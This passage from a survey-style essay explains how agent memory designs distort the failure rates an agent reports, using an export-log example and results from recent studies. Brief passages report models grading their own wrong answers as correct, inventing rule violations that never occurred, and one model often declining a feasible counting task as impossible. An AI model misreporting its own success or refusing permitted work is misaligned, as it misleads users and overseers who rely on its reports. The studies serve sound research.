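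Date ranges are little help when the user wants to know the date. To answer "When did the export last fail?", a program needs to find the failures and sort them by event time. *KITE* (2026) describes a system that can do this. A language model turns each conversation into entries labelled with topics, people, events and, where known, event times, which are kept separate from the conversation date. For each question, the model writes a search plan with explicit conditions, and ordinary software runs it. The plan can include a time range and instructions to sort, limit or count the results. If nothing matches, the software loosens some conditions in a fixed order and, if that fails, reports no match. A separate word search may still supply evidence, which the software marks as a fallback.

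For the export question, such a plan could select failed exports, sort them by event time and keep the last. If the model had omitted or mislabelled the latest failure when creating the entries, the plan would still miss it, and the answer would again be too early.

### Keeping facts that are no longer true

An agent also needs outdated records to answer questions about the past. *CALM* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who moved from Seattle to Boston. Its system keeps the Seattle record but marks it as superseded and gives it an end date. The system normally excludes that record when answering questions about the present, but can include it for questions about the period when the user lived in Seattle. It never treats a record as outdated because of age alone.

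After this check, CALM scores the remaining records on relevance, validity, fit with the question, and the risk that they will mislead. It blocked 81.3% of misleading records and kept 72.1% of useful ones. The 28% of useful records it lost could include the one describing the latest event. Compared with the best alternative memory manager, CALM was 3.7 points more accurate on current facts and 9.3 points more accurate on past ones.

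However, superseding can go wrong with repeated events. CALM can treat a change in a task's status as a conflict and let the new record supersede the old one. If it treated the export as a single continuing task, a success on day 98 could supersede the failure on day 97, and CALM might then leave out the failure when asked about current reliability. Treating each export job as a separate event avoids this.

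The table shows accuracy on temporal questions with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, writing the answers.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 88.2% | 31.6% |
| Similarity search over conversations | 67.9% | 39.8% |
| EverMemOS | 89.7% | 77.4% |
| LightMem | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| CALM | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| KITE | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Putting the whole history in the prompt produced poor scores on LongMemEval-S, where the prompts averaged about 105,000 tokens. Among the top results on that benchmark, KITE leads LightMem by only two questions, and the scores come from separate studies.

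KITE's other experiments give better evidence for its search method. With the same stored entries, it answered 86.0% of all LongMemEval-S questions correctly, compared with 76.9% for similarity search. When the researchers changed its ranking to put the newest conversations first, its accuracy on LoCoMo's temporal questions fell from 92.2% to 45.5%.

### What the scores leave out

These scores don't show whether wrong dates were too early or too late. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) reproduces the instructions for judging LongMemEval's temporal answers, under which the judge answers only yes or no and accepts an error of one day. If the right answer is ten days ago, "40 days ago" and "three days ago" are both marked wrong, although a missing record of the latest event could explain only the first.

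LongMemEval's update questions also involve just two conversations, so they don't test whether an agent can find the last of 38 similar failures. Other benchmarks come closer to testing this. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) introduced EpBench, which uses invented books in which similar events recur. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) reports that 90 of the 686 questions in its version of EpBench match six or more events. *REMem* (2026) tests counting and the ordering of events. But none of these tests compares an agent's estimated failure rates for two periods with the true rates.

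A more informative test would record the stated date minus the true date, in days. For questions about the last occurrence, missing records would produce negative errors, while mistaking a later write time for the event time would tend to produce positive ones. The test should also vary the number of similar events and the time between them, since both affect how much a single missing record changes the answer.

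## What gets written, merged and reinforced before any question is asked

Up to now, the export agent's store has held one record for each of its 1,000 jobs, so the store rate has equalled the event rate. But many memory systems skip some events, merge similar records, save conclusions in place of events, and promote records that earlier searches returned. By the time a user asks how often the export fails, even an agent that reads the whole store may get the wrong answer.

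### How merging turns 3.8% into 43%

Suppose a nightly cleanup program merges the 962 routine successes into 50 notes, such as "All exports completed on days 31 and 32", and leaves the 38 failures alone because their error messages might be useful. The store now holds 88 records, so the store rate is 43.2% and the storage gap is +39.4 points. Ten records drawn at random would include about four failures on average, compared with 0.4 before the merge.

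The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of failures divided by the number of successes:

store odds = event odds × (share of failures kept / share of successes kept)

The program kept all the failures but only 50/962, or 5.2%, of the successes as separate records. That multiplies the odds by about 19, from 0.040 to 0.76, which corresponds to a rate of 43.2%. Other policies give very different rates for the same 1,000 jobs:

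| What the store keeps | Success records | Failure records | Store rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job | 962 | 38 | 3.8% |
| Every failure, and successes as 50 notes | 50 | 38 | 43.2% |
| Failures only | 0 | 38 | 100% |
| One record for each kind of outcome | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Every success, and failures as two notes | 962 | 2 | 0.2% |

Merging distorts trends too. If the 50 notes cover early and recent successes in proportion, the failure rate seems to triple, from 28% before day 90 to 83% after it, when it actually rose tenfold.

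A merged note can preserve the denominator by stating the number of events, as in "All 20 exports completed on days 31 and 32". The agent then has to add up the numbers from all 50 notes instead of counting records.

### Why systems don't store everything

Merging can greatly improve answers to questions about facts. Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ROAM* by adding distracting records to a store while keeping the relevant ones fixed. The prompt had room for only 256 tokens of memory. A system that kept every record separate answered 87.0% of questions correctly with no distractors and 24.4% with eight. ROAM merges related records, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.9% with one of the models that managed its store.

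Designers also have reasons to store only one kind of outcome. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compared memories built from successes, from failures and from both. When the memory held condensed histories of what the agent did, successes alone worked best on both models tested. When it held general principles, failures alone worked best on one of the two models. The failure rate calculated from a store built this way would be 0% if it held only successes and 100% if it held only failures.

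*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a variant of Generative Agents that gives negative memories a higher importance score when it writes them. The agent then retrieves those memories more often. The higher scores also make it more likely to write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from its memories, so one failure can leave several records.

A system can even record failures that never happened. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, studied models that improve an agent by editing its prompts, filters and safety checks. Every episode in their test was legal, so the right response was to change nothing. Models that made a single proposal invented violations only when three conditions held together: the data contained a rule-like pattern, the set of possible rules was open-ended, and the instruction presupposed failures. Using "What went wrong?" as the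 memory-writing prompt after every job would meet the last condition.

### Same words, different events

Deduplication is meant to remove repeated records of one event, but it can also remove records of separate events that look alike. In *AIM* (2026), a model compares each new memory with the existing ones and creates a record, updates an old one or, if an existing memory already captures the content, does nothing. Under that rule, the model would not record a second "Export completed" message, even though it reports another job.

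When a system removes duplicate memories, the copy it keeps affects dates as well as counts. *Fortunate Recall* describes a deduplication step that keeps the older entry, which is often more generic, and so loses numbers that appeared only in the newer one. If the export agent's system treated the timeout on day 97 as a duplicate of one on day 3, the last timeout in its store would be dated day 3.

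*SLICE-Mem* (2026) handles this more carefully. Its exact-text rule ignores dates and capitalization when it compares entries, but it merges identical entries about events only if they come from the same source. This keeps separate purchases, meetings or task steps from being merged just because they share the same wording. In the export log, the job number could serve as the source, so three records of one failed job would merge, while records of three different failed jobs would stay separate.

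Keeping the original memories makes a bad merge reversible. ROAM stores them as evidence, but only the merged versions can be selected for the prompt. A program could still count the originals, but a model that answers from the prompt depends on what the merged text includes.

*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) also archives the originals and checks each merge before accepting it. It uses several prompts to have a model judge whether the new text loses anything, and a separate test to measure how much of the source the text covers. An audit found no lost facts in 100 merges that passed, compared with 18 in 100 unchecked merges. However, the checks limited the reduction in the active store to 1.42%. The merged record takes the latest date among its sources, so it preserves the date of the last occurrence but not the first.

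### A rule drawn from one case

Some memories contain only the lessons that a model drew from events. *Hippo* (2026) describes a web agent that had to list a user's software repositories with more than 100 stars. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and the lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts, although each task had repositories to name.

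A later version instead wrote a procedure for checking the star counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers had made two changes at once, one of which was hiding the reference answer from the writer, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki tested more systematically whether a lesson can turn one chance event into a lasting preference. The study used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same to use. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one world, each tool had 240 logged runs, of which the better tool had succeeded in 202 and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

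In the experiment mentioned earlier, a model first read a scripted run in which the better tool failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it using the published instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson from the failed run, and 0.4% of the time with either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run of the better tool.

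The lesson had almost no effect by itself. When models had a lesson written from a failure but the previous run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Lucky successes also did little harm. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

To separate the lesson's effect from that of the failure itself, Nakayashiki compared how much the choice depended on the last outcome with each memory item:

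(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 points

The first bracket is the worse-tool rate after a failure minus the rate after a success, with a lesson from the matching outcome. The second is the same difference with the irrelevant note. The effect was 4.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 5.3) in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points (16.0 to 20.3) in the other half. Only the 4.2-point effect clearly measures error, because failures in the other half could have come in clusters. The two halves also used different worlds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the statement.

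The average hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for this calculation. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The other six were more susceptible, as these rates of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure show:

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, same instructions for both outcomes | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions |
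|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The last two columns show the results of changing the writing instructions. ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for successes and failures. The failure instructions tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes there was a mistake. One change added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The other used a single set of instructions for both outcomes and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The single set of instructions produced a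 lower average, but neither change helped every model.

A lesson could name the worse tool without misleading the model. Two-thirds of the lessons Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about failures named that tool, but one of them described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok 4.7's lessons never named it but still changed Grok's choices.

The study covers one lesson, read once, in invented worlds with two options. It did not involve retrieval or a growing store, and the models could check the lesson against a complete log, which many agents can't do. It also had no control that repeated the failure as a plain record, so it can't show whether the advice caused the effect or whether mentioning the failure a second time was enough. No failure in the study was a sign that a tool had become worse, so the revised instructions might also stop agents from learning about real faults.

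### Agents that grade their own work

The export log records whether each job failed, but for many tasks an agent has to judge for itself whether it succeeded, and a wrong judgement becomes a wrong record. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions and graded their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers did not check correctness in exactly the same way for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

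The same study then tested an agent that writes database queries, using the 1,534 questions of the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. It marked 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones as correct.

Those shares determine what failure rate the store would show. The agent got 54.0% of the questions right, so 46% of its queries were wrong, but only 24% of those had a failing grade. Adding the correct queries that it marked as wrong gives

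0.46 × 0.24 + 0.54 × 0.10 = 16.4%

An agent that counted its own recorded failures would therefore report a failure rate of 16% when the true rate was 46%. The storage gap is negative here, unlike in the merged export log.

Wrong grades also affect later work. The agent made more errors when more of the past cases it retrieved were wrong but marked as correct. This held for both easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The researchers' model predicts that 28% of the cases marked as correct would be wrong if earlier wrong grades had no effect on later errors. With that effect included, it predicts 45%, close to the 42% they observed.

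The same agent scored 52.4% without memory, so self-graded memory still helped a little. The agent reached 56.9% when the software lowered the grades of suspicious cases, such as queries that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. In the factual test, regrading by a stronger model helped much less than checking answers against retrieved evidence, because the stronger model tended to make the same mistakes as the original grader.

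Counts of past usefulness can mislead in a similar way. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that write lessons and then label them as helpful or harmful. One rule required an agent to supply an answer whenever it finished a task, although many tasks required none. The model labelled this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. With such rules in the prompt, it gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them.

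Every task ended with the step that the rule described, so the rule could be labeled each time, but the labels weren't based on a comparison with tasks done without it. Pham and colleagues made this kind of comparison by randomly including or leaving out each group of lessons on practice tasks. They kept the groups that raised the success rate, then used fresh tasks to choose among several versions of the memory. Average success was 66.9%, compared with 53.8% when the agent chose which lessons to keep and 54.1% with no lessons.

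### What repeated rewriting does

Even accurate records can become less useful if a model keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave the model correct solutions to the same puzzles and had it update its notes after each one. By the tenth round, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6%. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the solutions did not cause the drop.

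A larger test used 33 puzzles and ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The model could solve these puzzles without memory, which may inflate the first figure but doesn't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| How the system updates its notes | Accuracy |
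|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original cases and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Hiding the old notes helped because earlier mistakes could no longer influence new notes. But the model still did worse with these notes than with the original cases, so it lost some information the first time it summarised them. Some notes also combined different kinds of puzzle or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

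More capable models also declined. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still a net gain.

All these scores measure puzzle solving, so any effect on remembered frequencies is an inference. A running total seems especially vulnerable, because each rewrite replaces the previous number. If a model updated "the export has failed 12 times" correctly 99% of the time, it would have a 68% chance of making 38 updates without a mistake. Ordinary software can add one to a counter without that risk.

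### When retrieval leads to more retrieval

Some systems also raise a record's score when a search returns it, which makes the next search more likely to return it. If two failure records match a question equally well, the one returned first gets a higher score, which can keep the other out of the prompt from then on.

MEMOIR has such a rule. After each answer, it updates every retrieved record:

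new importance = min(1, old importance + 0.30 × overlap / (rank + 1))

Overlap is the share of the record's words that also appear in the answer. If the answer contains half the words of the top-ranked record, and ranks start at 1, the record's importance rises by 0.30 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.075. After 14 such answers, its importance reaches the maximum of 1, which roughly doubles the part of its score that comes from similarity. It can then tie with an uncredited record that matches the question twice as well.

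Importance never decreases in MEMOIR. Anand and colleagues found that letting it decay made the system worse at questions that combine several pieces of evidence, because records can become useful again after a long gap. They recognise that their rule creates a feedback loop, and counter it with a bonus for records that searches have rarely returned:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + queries so far) / (1 + times retrieved))

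After 100 queries, a record that has never been retrieved gets a bonus of 0.11, and one retrieved 14 times gets 0.03. This difference of 0.08 can change the order of two records with similar scores, but it can't outweigh a large difference in importance.

On the LoCoMo benchmark, credit without the bonus raised the share of relevant records in the top five by 0.42 points, which could be chance. With the bonus, the share rose by 1.13 points, or by 1.50 when the system gave credit only for answers the model was confident about. The system therefore found slightly more of the evidence it needed, but these results don't show whether the retrieved records were typical of the store. Anand and colleagues warn that a confidently wrong answer can reinforce irrelevant records.

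Past use can also determine which records survive. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a record's strength rises with the logarithm of how often the system has accessed it, and stronger records take longer to reach the state labelled "forgotten". The logarithm limits the advantage of frequently used records, since the first access adds about eight times as much strength as the eleventh.

### When the loop corrects itself

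Feedback doesn't always entrench the first winner. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score that can fall as well as rise:

memory worth = successes with the record / (successes + failures with the record)

Both counts include only tasks for which the system retrieved the record. In one simulation, the program drew eight of 100 artificial memories for each task, favouring those with higher scores. After 10,000 tasks, the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the memories' true usefulness, compared with 0.89 when every memory had the same chance of selection. If an overrated memory was drawn more often, it was also drawn for more failed tasks, which lowered its score.

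This correction needs conditions that many agents don't meet. The simulation recorded true outcomes, whereas many agents grade their own work. It also kept each memory's usefulness constant. Finally, it drew memories at random, so a low-scoring memory could still be drawn and raise its score, whereas top-k retrieval would stop testing it.

The feedback in the simulation was probably weak as well. In Simsek's basic set-up, success depends on the average usefulness of all eight memories, so one memory's score can settle only between about 0.44 and 0.56. If the feedback test used the same set-up and defined the selection formula's temperature in the usual way, the best memory would be only about 4% more likely to be selected than the worst. A system that strongly favoured high scores might behave differently.

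In other simulations, the score was misleading even though it could fall. When useful specialist memories were retrieved only for hard tasks, they collected more failures, and the correlation between score and true usefulness dropped to −0.33. When a useful memory and a nearly useless one always appeared together, both scored about 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when the useful memory appeared alone in at least 30% of tasks.

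In any case, the score measures how useful a record is, not how often the event it describes happens.

### When an agent retrieves its own conclusions

Feedback can also occur when an agent's answers are saved as new records. Suppose the export agent wrongly tells a user that half of all exports fail, and the system saves that answer. The next time someone asks, the search may return it, and the agent may repeat it and save another copy. After ten questions, there could be ten records of a 50% failure rate, all from a single mistake.

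In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop with a store that never deletes anything. Most runs ended near one of two extremes, with the store holding either few false records or almost only false ones. The best predictor of which outcome occurred was how readily the model repeated false records in its prompt. When the store grew only through the agent's own answers, the threshold between the two outcomes was 1/k, where k is the number of records retrieved.

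As a rough estimate, if a small share f of the records is false and each prompt contains k records, about k × f of the prompts will contain a false one. If the model repeats it with probability γ, about k × f × γ of the new records will be false. This exceeds f when γ is above 1/k. With eight records in the prompt, a model that repeats a lone false record more than one time in eight will increase the share of false records.

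The threshold predicted the direction of 353 out of 360 runs that used real facts. Even with larger models, false records took over in 85% of runs. Most of the experiments drew records at random, and switching to similarity ranking changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary agent.

Chen and colleagues also tried several remedies. Adding verified records early worked better than adding the same number later. Accepting only conclusions that agreed with the existing records backfired when most of those records were false, and left stores in which about 99% of records were false.

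## How the language model turns retrieved records into an estimate

Once the software has pasted the records into the prompt, the only gap left to explain is the reading gap, which is the difference between the retrieved rate and the model's stated estimate. In the first example, six of the ten retrieved records were failures and the model answered "about half", so the reading gap was −10 percentage points. The model may have miscounted, or it may have had a good reason to estimate lower than 60%.

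### Taking the records at face value

If the model treats the ten records as a random sample, it will answer 60%. The reading gap is then zero, and the error in the user's answer is the whole retrieval gap of +56.2 points.

The model could instead correct for the search favouring failures. If each failure was 38 times as likely as each success to reach the prompt, the retrieved odds of six failures to four successes, or 1.5, correspond to true odds of 1.5/38 = 0.039, a failure rate of 3.8%. But the prompt normally lacks the information the model would need to work out that factor of 38.

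The model could also combine the records with what it learned in training about how often exports fail. Suppose its starting estimate is 5%, and it gives that estimate the same weight as 20 earlier jobs with one failure. Adding the ten records makes seven failures in 30 jobs, or 23%.

The answer of 60% is the only one with no reading gap, and it is the furthest from the truth. When retrieval is biased, an accurate estimate requires a large reading gap in the opposite direction.

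No study covered here shows which of these a model does with retrieved records. An experimenter could find out by giving a model the same ten records three times and asking each time how often failures happen. The prompt would describe the records as a random draw, as the top results of a search for failures, or without saying how they were chosen. A model that allows for selection would give its lowest estimate when told the records came from a search for failures. Asking the same question without any records would show the model's starting belief.

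The closest existing test is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). It concerns survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed some filter. The model judges how well a trait separates good candidates from bad ones. In one version, it learns what share of each group has the trait. Both shares lie between 90% and 95%, so the trait is nearly useless. In the other, it learns only the share among the good candidates. An agent would be in the same position if it knew that 93% of failed exports ran at night but not what share of successful ones did.

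The model rates the trait's importance from 1 to 7, and the bias score is

score = (rating without the comparison − rating with it) / larger of the two ratings

The average over 20 models was 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82, about what a model would score if it raised its rating from 1 to 5.

These models apparently gave one-sided evidence too much weight, but the score is hard to interpret. A model that ignored the comparison even when it was available would score 0, so a low score doesn't show that a model is cautious. A rating of 4, the middle of the scale, is reasonable when the comparison is missing, but a model that moved there from 1 would score 0.75. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

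### The pull of the latest outcome

A model can give some records too much weight even when its prompt contains all of them. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people and models choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player saw what both options had paid.

In the first of four tasks, option A always gave zero points, while option B gave one point 90% of the time and lost ten points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The second task reversed B's gains and losses. In the other two, each option gave points half the time, and B gave more. Both options gave points at the same time in the third task, while exactly one of them gave points each time in the fourth.

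The study had 110 human players and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model played 40 times per task in an ordinary chat and 40 times with the full list of past outcomes repeated in every prompt.

On average, the models' choices resembled people's. In the first task, people chose the losing option B 71% of the time and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, as though the rare loss were even rarer than it was.

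The models' choices changed from trial to trial very differently from people's. The models reacted strongly on the trial after a rare outcome, but the reaction had almost disappeared one trial later. People's reaction was weakest three trials after the rare outcome and then grew again. In earlier research, it peaked after about 12 to 15 trials, as if people expected the event to recur. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this wave-like reaction to people looking for patterns in the sequence.

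The table shows how often each player's choices matched two simple strategies, averaged over the four tasks.

| Strategy | Gemini, full list | Gemini, chat | GPT, full list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever paid more last time | 84% | 91% | 82% | 78% | 67% |
| Choose whatever has paid more on average | 67% | 57% | 61% | 51% | 65% |

Some of these matches would occur even if the model ignored the last outcome. In the first task, a model that always chose B would match the last-outcome strategy about 90% of the time. The fourth task is more informative, because always choosing B would match only about half the time. Both models in the chat set-up matched the strategy in every choice.

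An export agent that read its log this way would abandon a tool after one failure and return to it after one success, regardless of how the other 998 jobs went. The effect persisted when the prompt listed every outcome, so retrieval couldn't have caused it.

However, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not calculate an average in writing. No study covered here repeats the four tasks on newer models. Related tests suggest the effect is not universal. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from decks of cards with different rewards and occasional penalties. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models learned to prefer the profitable decks faster than people did, though they were more sensitive to how often the penalties came. In Nakayashiki's study, 11 models from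 2026 almost never dropped the better tool after a chance failure unless they had also read a lesson about it.

### Adding one recent example

Researchers test language models for the availability heuristic by putting an example of the event in the prompt, where it stands in for a memory that comes easily to mind. Malberg and colleagues have the model estimate the probability of an outcome in steps of ten percentage points, once with a recent example of that outcome and once without.

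Malberg and colleagues report a score of 0.13 for GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1. Raising an estimate from 70% to 80% would produce about that score. The model scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number mentioned in the question.

Raising the estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because the test gives no history and the recent case may be the best evidence available. If the prompt included the whole export log, one more failure should raise the historical rate only from 3.8% (38 of 1,000) to 3.9% (39 of 1,001). If the test stated the history, there would be a right answer to compare the estimate with.

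Newer work doesn't settle the size of the effect. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on several biases in judgement, using Malberg and colleagues' questions. Adding the element meant to trigger a bias changed the models' answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 percentage points respectively. These averages can't show the effect of one recent example, because they combine different biases, such as anchoring and reluctance to abandon past investments, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

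Huang and colleagues classify availability under a separate group of biases, but they test that group by asking models to choose between two texts. The order of the texts changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

### Records that look alike

Similar records can also lead a model to report events that never happened. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts about which person was in which place, then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. The models correctly identified almost all the real pairs. But when each person or place appeared in more pairs, up to 20, the models accepted more false pairs made by recombining real ones.

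In an export log, the same few error types similarly recur across many days and kinds of file. A model might recognise every real failure and still report a permission error on a day that had only a timeout. That would inflate its estimates of how often particular kinds of failure happen, although Cao and colleagues tested recognition, not frequency estimates.

### Giving the model the whole history

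Many models now accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Assuming 30 tokens per record, the whole export log would take only 30,000. Including all of it makes the retrieved rate equal to the store rate, so the retrieval gap disappears. Any storage gap remains, and the model has to count through 1,000 records instead of 20.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, measured how well models do this. Part of their benchmark consists of long lists of short texts, such as messages or reviews, each with a date and a user. The questions ask how many texts belong to each category, which category is most common, or how the mix changed after a certain date. Sorting any single text into its category is easy. A numerical answer earns

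score = 0.75^|answer − correct count|

If the right count is 38, an answer of 37 earns 0.75 and an answer of 28 about 0.06.

Scores fell as the lists grew, and most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 was right more often when it answered (52.8%), but it attempted only 32% of the questions and often described the task as impossible. For a user who needs a failure rate, a refusal is probably less harmful than a confident wrong number. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer 45% of the time because it used up its output limit while reasoning.

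Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each text, so the main difficulty was finding and adding up the right items. An export log already labels every job as a success or a failure, so it more closely resembles this easier, labeled version of the test.

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a system that identifies relevant records as the model processes them and keeps a compact tally of the distinct ones outside the model. On 174 questions, the system raised accuracy by 63.2 points with a Qwen model and 56.3 with a Gemma model, compared with having the model reason directly over the full text. This result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models miscount histories they can see in full.

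Reading everything can still be better than searching. Another part of Oolong has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a role-playing game. When GPT-5 had to search one or two transcripts in up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them whole, even though it could run code on what it found.

### The same records in a different order

A model's answer can depend on the order of the records, even though the failure rate doesn't. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, asked 15 models to name the larger category in lists of 2,000 short texts, with 1,100 from one category and 900 from another. They then rearranged the same texts, for example by putting those from the larger category at the start, in the middle or at the end.

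The gap in accuracy between the best and worst arrangements was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 40 percentage points, and was about 90 points for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 26B. Models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half of them did worst when it was in the middle.

Mistakes on individual texts can't explain this. Even a model that had an independent 10% chance of misclassifying each text would name the wrong majority only about once in a billion tries.

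The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces from four models, all leading to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through texts from the beginning of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Reasoning traces may not show everything a model computes. The models also had at most 20,000 tokens for both reasoning and answer, or ten per text, which made it hard to list every text. But when the researchers gave one model five times that allowance, the order of the texts still had a pronounced effect.

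Suppose a model estimated the export's failure rate from the first 200 records in its prompt. If the software sorted the log from oldest to newest, those records would include four failures, a rate of 2%. If it sorted the log from newest to oldest, they would include 22, a rate of 11%. Neither estimate is close to the historical rate of 3.8%, even though both prompts contain the same records.

Retrieval rules can influence the reading gap in the same way. If the software pastes records in order of score, a recency weight affects both which records the model receives and which come first.

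Shorter lists reduce the problem but may not remove it. The reasoning traces mentioned nearly every text when there were only 100 or 200, yet Chen and colleagues still found order effects with 100. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a related pattern over 15 rounds of a game. The researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to recover an opponent's past moves from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. That doesn't prove the model used the middle moves less, and Cao and colleagues found no such dip when models only had to recognise words from a list.

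### Compared with the retrieval gap

On ordinary factual questions, retrieval causes more errors than the model's reading of the retrieved records. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, with five retrieved records for each question.

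An error counted as a retrieval failure if the records didn't contain enough information to answer, including cases where the system had lost the information when it wrote the record. It counted as a utilization failure if at least one relevant record was in the prompt and the answer was still wrong. Across the nine combinations, retrieval failures occurred on 11% to 46% of questions and utilization failures on 4% to 8%.

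The table shows the results when the system stored raw pieces of conversation. The last column gives utilization failures as a share of the questions that were not retrieval failures.

| Search method | Correct | Retrieval failures | Utilization failures | Utilization failures when retrieval succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 59.2% | 35.3% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Similarity | 77.9% | 15.8% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
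| Both, reranked by a model | 81.1% | 11.4% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

Goyal and Ray's test of verbatim chunks gave a similar picture.

These proportions probably understate how often the model makes reading errors when it has to count. A lookup question may need only one good record, and the model can ignore the others. Even with the best search method in the table, only 29% of the retrieved records were relevant, or about 1.5 out of five. To estimate a rate, the model has to classify every record correctly, recognise duplicates and keep a total, and any mistake can change the answer.

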